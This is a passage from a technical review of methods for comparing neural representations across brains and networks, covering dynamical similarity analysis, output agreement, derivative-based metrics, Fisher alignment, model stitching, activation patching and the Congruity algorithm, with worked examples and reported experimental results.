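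Bertram and colleagues also tested recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex. They selected about 100 neurons, either spread across the encoding manifold or concentrated in ten clusters, and compared each selection with the full population it came from. RSA and CKA were usually high for both kinds of selection, while the Gromov–Wasserstein score was higher for the neurons that were spread out. This partly follows from the design, since the Gromov–Wasserstein score is higher when a selection covers the manifold. A defender of RSA could see its high scores as an advantage, because they suggest that a small sample of neurons can reveal the population's geometry. Neither test compared two different brains or a model with a brain, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not yet checked the Gromov–Wasserstein measure against known circuit differences in such a comparison.

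### Using the time course

Most RSA studies average each response over time or choose a single moment. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow and colleagues proposed in 2023, compares how activity changes from one moment to the next. As Bertram and colleagues describe it, the method first reduces each system's responses to a few dimensions. It then fits a linear rule to them:

$$x(t+1)\approx A\,x(t)$$

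The vector x(t) usually includes several earlier time steps, which helps a linear rule approximate more complicated dynamics. DSA compares the two systems' matrices A after finding the rotation or reflection that makes them most alike.

DSA can distinguish some systems that RSA cannot, even with an RDM computed at every time step. Suppose every stimulus makes two units oscillate in the same way, while a third unit holds a constant value that depends on the stimulus. The oscillation takes 36 time steps in one system and 18 in another. Because it is the same for every stimulus, it adds nothing to the distances between stimuli, and the two systems have the same RDM both at every time step and on average. But activity rotates by 10° per step in the first system and 20° in the second, and DSA separates them because no change of axes can turn one rotation into the other.

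DSA requires recordings that show in enough detail how activity changes over time. It can't be applied to a network that gives one fixed response to each image, and fMRI is too slow to follow rapid changes in neural activity. The fitted rule also describes only the activity that the tested stimuli evoked, so different stimuli might reveal different dynamics.

Sparse recording may also be a problem for DSA. Bertram and colleagues scaled DSA so that each full population would score 1 against itself. Subsets of about 100 neurons averaged between 0.33 and 0.88 against the same full populations, for responses to moving gratings in five areas of mouse visual cortex. A low DSA score between two brains, or between a brain and a model, could therefore come from recording too few neurons rather than from different dynamics.

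## Comparisons that use outputs, derivatives and interventions

All the measures so far start from recorded responses. An experimenter who can do more than record can also compare two systems' final outputs, measure how responses change when a stimulus changes slightly, or alter the responses and observe the effect. Most of these methods need access available only for artificial networks.

| Method | What the experimenter must be able to do | What it adds to the recorded responses | Reach beyond the tested inputs |
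|---|---|---|---|
| Output comparison | Run both systems on chosen inputs | Final answers | None, but new inputs are cheap for networks |
| Input derivatives | Differentiate the systems, or present slightly altered stimuli | How responses change near each stimulus | A small neighbourhood of each stimulus |
| Weight derivatives | Read the weights, with labels for the inputs | How training would change the network | None |
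| Stitching | Run one network's later layers on another's responses | Whether one layer can stand in for another | None |
| Activation patching | Overwrite responses inside the system | Whether the output depends on a given response | None |
| Congruity | Alter the parts that do not matter for a task | How much representations can vary under one algorithm | None |

### Comparing outputs

If "function" means the mapping from inputs to final outputs, the most direct test is to give two systems the same inputs and compare their outputs. The experimenter does not have to choose a layer or a distance, and the comparison can detect differences that RSA ignores because of its invariances. OR and NOR have the same RDM even on all four inputs, but comparing their outputs on any one input distinguishes them. Network D and the OR network with the same hidden layer give different outputs for the input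 11.

The simplest score is the proportion of inputs on which two systems agree, but accurate systems agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, are both right on 81% of inputs and both wrong on 1%. They therefore match in correctness on 82%. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020, subtracts this expected match:

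$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{observed}}-c_{\text{expected}}}{1-c_{\text{expected}}}$$

If the two classifiers actually match on 91% of inputs, κ is 0.5, so they tend to fail on the same inputs. The measure uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it can also compare a network with a person.

Two networks can agree on familiar inputs while using completely different features. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained networks on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. One network learned to classify by digit shape and another by background colour. On images in which each digit always had its own colour, both were more than 98% accurate, so they must have given the same answer at least 96% of the time. If the ten colours were assigned at random, a network that uses only colour and one that uses only shape would agree about one time in ten.

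The same kind of test works on photographs. Smith and colleagues compared a network trained on ImageNet with one trained on a stylised version of ImageNet, in which local texture does not reveal the category. The table shows how often each network's five best guesses included the correct category.

| Network | Ordinary photographs | Stylised photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary photographs | 92.9% | 16.4% |
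| Trained on stylised photographs | 82.6% | 79.0% |

These shifts revealed the difference because the experimenters knew which cue to change. A shift chosen without this knowledge might not reveal it. For instance, the small transformers that agreed on familiar strings of brackets diverged only when the brackets were nested more deeply than in training.

Comparing outputs is as vulnerable to aliasing as RSA is, although for artificial networks it is much easier to use many inputs. If two networks agree on 92 random inputs, the experimenter can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 3% of the inputs in the population. With 10,000 inputs, that limit falls to 0.03%.

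Two systems can produce the same output for every input but compute it in different ways, as networks D and E do for XOR. Comparing outputs also provides little information about a single brain area, because a person's behaviour depends on many areas at once.

### How responses change around each stimulus

The functions cos θ and cos 5θ are both 0 at 90°, but their slopes there are −sin 90° = −1 and −5 sin 450° = −5. An experimenter who measures the slope as well as the response can tell them apart at a single direction.

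Measuring slopes helps constrain how a system responds to inputs between the tested ones. In the earlier calculation for smooth functions on a circle, 63 equally spaced directions kept the difference between two systems below 0.1. Suppose that one rotation aligns both the responses and their slopes at every tested direction, and that each system's slope changes by at most 1 per radian. The systems can then differ by at most r² at a distance of r radians from a tested direction, so ten equally spaced directions are enough to keep the difference below 0.1. The experimenter still has to assume a limit on how quickly the slopes change, and this limit excludes frequency 5 in advance.

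With many units and input dimensions, the slopes of each unit along each dimension form a matrix called the Jacobian, J. A small change v in the stimulus moves the response by about Jv, so the squared length of this movement is about vᵀJᵀJv. The matrix JᵀJ, called the pullback metric, gives the distances between responses to neighbouring inputs, and rotating the responses leaves it unchanged. For the two-unit system with frequency m, it is the number m² at every direction, which is 1 for frequency 1 and 25 for frequency 5.

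If the responses are noisy, the same matrix, adjusted for the noise, is the Fisher information, which measures how well an ideal observer could detect a small change. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) used it to compare two models of vision around a single image. The eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues are the distortions that a model predicts people will see most and least easily, so researchers can test the model by measuring how easily people see them. Feather and colleagues used the same matrix to find their pairs of faint patterns.

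Metric similarity analysis (MSA) turns this local comparison into a score for whole networks. In *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026) compare the two networks' pullback metrics at each input and average the results over inputs. At each input, they find the directions in which the first network is most and least sensitive relative to the second. If λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>m</sub> are the ratios of the first network's squared sensitivity to the second's in these two directions, the similarity at that input is √(λ<sub>m</sub>/λ<sub>1</sub>), which equals 1 when the two metrics are proportional.

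MSA gives a high similarity score to a flat sheet and the same sheet rolled up, because rolling preserves distances along the sheet, whereas CKA and Procrustes give a low one. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino report that MSA also distinguished networks that had reshaped their hidden layers during training from networks that had barely changed them, although common measures gave the two kinds high similarity scores.

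But MSA cannot distinguish frequency 1 from frequency 5. It ignores how sensitive a system is overall at each input, and a circle has only one dimension, so λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>m</sub> are equal and the similarity is always 1.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, keep the overall sensitivity. They choose k directions in which stimuli may change, average each system's pullback metric over all the stimuli, and compare the two averages. Their score for frequencies 1 and 5 is 1/25, or 0.04. However, a system with frequency 1 and responses five times as strong has the same pullback metric as the frequency-5 system, 25, so the score can't distinguish the two. Averaging also discards information about which stimuli each system is most sensitive to. A unit that responds with cos θ is most sensitive at 90° and one that responds with sin θ at 0°, but their squared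 slopes both average ½ over the whole circle.

A score of S guarantees that, for any mixture of small changes in the k directions, the two systems' average squared discriminability differs by a factor of at most (1/S)<sup>√k</sup>, apart from a small adjustment that keeps the calculation stable. With a score of 0.9, this limit is a factor of 1.5 for 16 directions but 18.5 for 768, so the guarantee is useful only when the experimenter cares about a few directions.

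In a test with independently trained eight-layer networks, the derivative-based score matched corresponding layers at most 93.8% of the time, compared with 94.4% for linear CKA. It needed 768 directions selected by principal component analysis to reach 93.8%, and random directions gave 85.1%. Derivatives therefore brought no advantage on this test, but the test used 1,024 images, so it does not show how much they would help with a few dozen, where the need is greater.

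Both methods can rate two networks as dissimilar even when they compute the same function. The two colour networks that tripled different units give identical outputs for every patch of light, but their pullback metrics differ, and both methods give them a similarity of 1/9. Comparing the derivatives of the final outputs instead would show no difference.

An experimenter can't calculate the derivatives of a brain area's responses directly, so they have to be estimated from responses to neighbouring stimuli. If each response has independent noise with standard deviation σ and the stimuli are δ apart, the error in the estimated derivative has standard deviation √2σ/δ. For two directions 0.1 radians apart, that is about 14 times the noise in a single response. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani therefore applied their method to mouse recordings in which the stimuli were striped patterns that varied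 in only three controlled ways, such as orientation.

### Derivatives with respect to the weights

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, differentiates with respect to a network's weights instead of its inputs. These derivatives describe how training on a task would change the network. For the weights of the output layer, the gradient g for one example consists of every product of a hidden activation and an output error. If a and e are the vectors of activations and errors for an example from one task, and a′ and e′ those for an example from another, then

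$$(g\cdot g')^2=(a\cdot a')^2\,(e\cdot e')^2$$

Fisher alignment is the average of this quantity over pairs of examples, scaled so that each task has an alignment of 1 with itself.

Sweeney proves that no measure based only on hidden responses can determine this alignment. Suppose two tasks use the same network but have different labels, such as "dog" and "cat" for one and "car" and "cup" for the other. Suppose also that only a task's own labels compete during its training. The hidden responses to any shared set of test stimuli are identical, so the RSA score is 1. But the two tasks' errors occur at different outputs, so e · e′ is always 0 and the Fisher alignment is 0.

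The difference matters for predicting which training data will help with a new task. In one experiment, a language model received the same prompts in every task but had to answer with different label words, so its activations were identical across tasks. A method based on activations alone picked the best source task 20% of the time, no better than guessing, while an estimate of Fisher alignment picked it 66.7% of the time. When the tasks were 100 naturally different domains of text, the Fisher estimate did about as well as methods based on activations.

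The proof is a strong argument against using RSA to predict how training will go, but a weaker one against using it to compare what two hidden layers compute, because the proof involves only one hidden layer and a score of 1 is correct. The method also requires the network's weights and a label for each input, and it describes only the examples the experimenter supplies.

### Joining one network to another

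Model stitching feeds the responses of one network's early layers into another network's later layers. A simple trained map, usually linear plus a constant, converts the first network's responses into inputs for the second, while both networks stay fixed. If the combined network performs about as well as the receiving network, the two layers joined by the map count as similar. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak argued in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) that it improves on measures such as CKA.

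They argue that adding a thousand units of random noise to a layer lowers its CKA with other layers but need not affect stitching, because the translating map can give those units zero weight. The map can discard irrelevant activity in the two colour networks in the same way, so a stitch between them works perfectly although their RSA score is 0.22. The result is also easy to interpret, because the stitching penalty is the increase in the receiving network's error rate, whereas nobody can say what the difference between a CKA of 0.8 and one of 0.9 means in practice.

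Bansal and colleagues found that stitching together networks trained from different starting weights added at most 3 percentage points of error. Stitching networks trained with labels to networks trained without them added at most 5 points, although CKA between such networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. They concluded that successful networks learn nearly equivalent representations. To check that the stitching map alone could not explain the low error, they stitched an untrained network into a trained one, and the added error was high.

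Later studies found that a stitch can succeed when the two layers are quite different. *Model Stitching* (2023) reports that a layer could be joined to far more layers than the near neighbours the researchers had expected it to fit. Networks D and E show how this can happen. Setting D's OR unit to the sum of E's two hidden responses, and its AND unit to 0, gives the correct XOR output for all four inputs, although the RSA score between the hidden layers is −1. For the input 11, D's readout then receives the hidden response that D normally gives to 00.

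Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested stitching on ten copies of an image classifier, ResNet-18. They checked whether each layer was measured as most similar to itself within its own network and to its counterpart in another copy. They trained the map between layers either by task training, which adjusts the map until the combined network classifies well, or by direct matching, which fits the map's output to the receiving network's usual responses without using the task.

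| Measure | Finds the same layer in the same network | Finds the counterpart in another copy |
|---|---|---|
| Stitching, task training | 64% | 35% |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100% | 66% |
| Fit of direct matching, without running the later layers | 100% | 93% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 96% |

When the map was trained on the task, another layer often scored higher than the layer itself. The training must have caused this, because it started from the directly matched map, which passed the test. Balogh and Jelasity built detectors for responses unlike those the receiving layers normally get, and found that task training mostly produced such responses. The trained map exploited the receiving layers instead of translating between representations. In a vision transformer, no measure identified a layer's counterpart in another copy of the network more than 35% of the time.

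Smith and colleagues' experiments bear more directly on what a network computes. They stitched the network that classified by background colour into the one that classified by digit shape, using images in which colour and digit matched. At every layer, the combined network was more accurate than the receiving network alone. The colour network might have passed on some information about shape without using it, so they repeated the test with images that contained no digits. The combined network was 100% accurate at every layer, although the receiving network had learned only from greyscale digits.

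They then replaced the first network with random clusters of points, one for each category, and fed these into the later layers of a network trained on ImageNet. From the fourth of five blocks onwards, accuracy was 100%, compared with 76% for the intact network on photographs. They also joined an ImageNet network without its final layer to the final layer of a network trained to recognise birdsong. The combination classified ten categories of photograph with 88% accuracy, while the birdsong network had reached 78% on its own task.

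Smith and colleagues attribute these successes to clustering. A linear map plus a constant can send ten cluster centres to any ten places, provided that no centre is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed). The receiving layers then only need to put each cluster in a different category. The later experiments depart from the usual method because the map learned a task that the receiving network had never performed. The first experiment follows the usual method and is enough to show that stitching can join networks that rely on different features.

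A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity regard failure after task training as good evidence that two layers are functionally different. Smith and colleagues object that training may not have found a suitable map. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* also lists this training as a source of unstable results.

The connection from alignment to stitching is firmer than the reverse. According to *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025), kernel alignment, the quantity on which CKA is based, gives a bound on a stitched network's error on new data. The stitch between D and E succeeds even though their linear CKA is only 0.2, so successful stitching does not imply high alignment.

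### Stitching with inputs that one network cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, fixed the method by changing the inputs used to train the map. For each training image, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the sending network responded almost exactly as it did to the image. They gave these new inputs to both networks and trained the map to reproduce the receiving network's behaviour on them. Then they tested the combined network on ordinary images. If the receiving network relies on features that the sending network ignores, it responds differently to the new inputs than to the original images, and the map learns the wrong translation.

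They tried this with a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs containing a pixel whose colour revealed the category. On photographs without the pixel, the network did barely better than chance. With ordinary stitching, its deep layers still appeared very similar to those of a normal network. With the new inputs, agreement between the combined network and the normal one fell to chance. Agreement fell less for a network trained without labels, and least for one that differed only in its starting weights.

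The repair works only if the map is trained on the receiving network's responses or predictions. When it was trained on the correct labels instead, the misleading successes remained, because both kinds of input have the same labels. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent measure of functional similarity to check theirs against, and that they studied only image classifiers.

Much of the improvement probably comes from the stimuli. The sending network treats each new input and its original as nearly identical, so the procedure is a search for aliasing. If the receiving network separates the two inputs, an RDM that included both would reveal the difference without stitching. Athanasiadis and colleagues note that earlier researchers had already computed CKA on such inputs. Stitching adds a result in terms of the network's predictions. But it requires running a network's later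 layers on altered responses, so a brain could at most supply the responses, not receive them.

### Replacing a response inside a network

RSA can show that a network's responses form a certain pattern, but not that the network uses them to produce its output. Activation patching tests whether it does by replacing the response at one place in the network during a run, usually with the response to a different input, and checking whether the output changes.

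David and Fomin combined the two methods. They told the language model Gemma-31B that the only valid order of the days of the week was a scrambled one. The RDM for the seven days then had an average RSA score of 0.87 with a circle in the scrambled order and −0.03 with a circle in the usual order. Next they asked the model which day came after a given day, and overwrote the activation at that day's name with the activation for another day.

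The model answered with the day that follows the substituted day in the scrambled order, for all 42 ordered pairs of days in each of two scrambles. Without the new rule, the same replacement made the model answer with the day that follows the substituted day in the usual order. A random vector of the same size had no more effect than chance. In models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the replacement worked only at early layers or for one of the two orders, although even a small model's RDM could match the imposed order better than chance.

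The patching shows that the model uses the identity of the day at that place and combines it with the order given in the prompt, but not that it uses the circular arrangement RSA found. The experimenters replaced a day's whole activation, so later layers could have looked up the next day even if all seven activations had been equally far apart. David and Fomin acknowledge that they have not identified which direction in the activations carries the effect. To test whether the model uses the circle, an experimenter would have to move an activation along it, instead of replacing it with another day's, and predict the model's answer.

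Patching is also limited to the prompts tried. An experiment can include all seven days, but not every way of asking about them. This experiment compared one model under two sets of instructions, rather than two different systems.

An interchange test extends the idea to two networks. Suppose both networks add three numbers, and the hypothesis is that each adds the first two before adding the third. The experimenter runs the first network on 2, 3 and 4 and the second on 1, 1 and 6. Using a map fitted on other examples, the experimenter then replaces the second network's response for 1 + 1 with the first network's response for 2 + 3. If the hypothesis is right, the second network's answer should change from 8 to 5 + 6 = 11. If the second network adds the last two numbers first, it has no sum of the first two to replace, and the prediction should fail. Comparing the networks' outputs would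 not detect this difference, because both orders of addition give the same total.

The map between the networks has to be simple. If any map is allowed, then under mild assumptions any network can count as carrying out any algorithm that produces the same outputs, as Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 (cited by Sun and Toneva, whose work is described next).

### Testing for a shared algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying the algorithm. They define an interpretation as a description of the steps by which a network performs a task, and an implementation as any network that the interpretation correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, and approximately equivalent if every implementation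 of either one is close to some implementation of the other.

Nobody can list all the implementations, so their algorithm, Congruity, takes samples. It starts with two networks and finds, by intervening on each, the parts that do not affect performance on the task. Altering or removing those parts produces variants that should still use the same algorithm. Each round then makes two comparisons:

1. Is a variant of the first network closer to another variant of the first network than to a variant of the second?
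2. Is a variant of the second network closer to another variant of the second network than to a variant of the first?

The distance is the error left when a linear map predicts one network's hidden responses from the other's, in both directions. If s is the number of times the answer is yes in n rounds, the score is

$$\text{congruity}=1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

When variants of the two networks are indistinguishable, each answer is yes half the time, so s/n is 1 and the score is 1. When every variant is closer to its own kind, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

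An ordinary similarity score does not show how large a difference must be to matter. This comparison measures differences against the variation that leaves the algorithm unchanged.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same solution. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions.

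The scores within a solution might be high because all its variants were generated from one handwritten network. The contrast between 0.43 and 0.01 is better evidence that the method responds to the algorithm, because the four sorting networks were written separately.

They also examined language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier work had found that GPT-2 models use one set of components for this task and Pythia models another. With 200 sentences and ten variants per model, congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier findings, but models in a family also share training data and design, so the high scores within families could reflect either a common algorithm or these other similarities. Two pairs of models from different families had unexpectedly high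 scores, which the researchers could not fully explain.

Their theorems give upper and lower bounds on the distance between two interpretations in terms of the distance between the networks' representations. The bounds are loose when the implementations of one interpretation vary widely, or when the networks' outputs differ. When two networks have the same hidden layer but different readouts, as D and the network that computes OR do, a comparison should therefore start with their outputs.

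Congruity also depends on correctly identifying which parts of a network matter, which the experimenter judges from a finite set of inputs. A component that has no effect on 200 sentences may matter for another, and altering it would then produce a variant that no longer uses the same algorithm.
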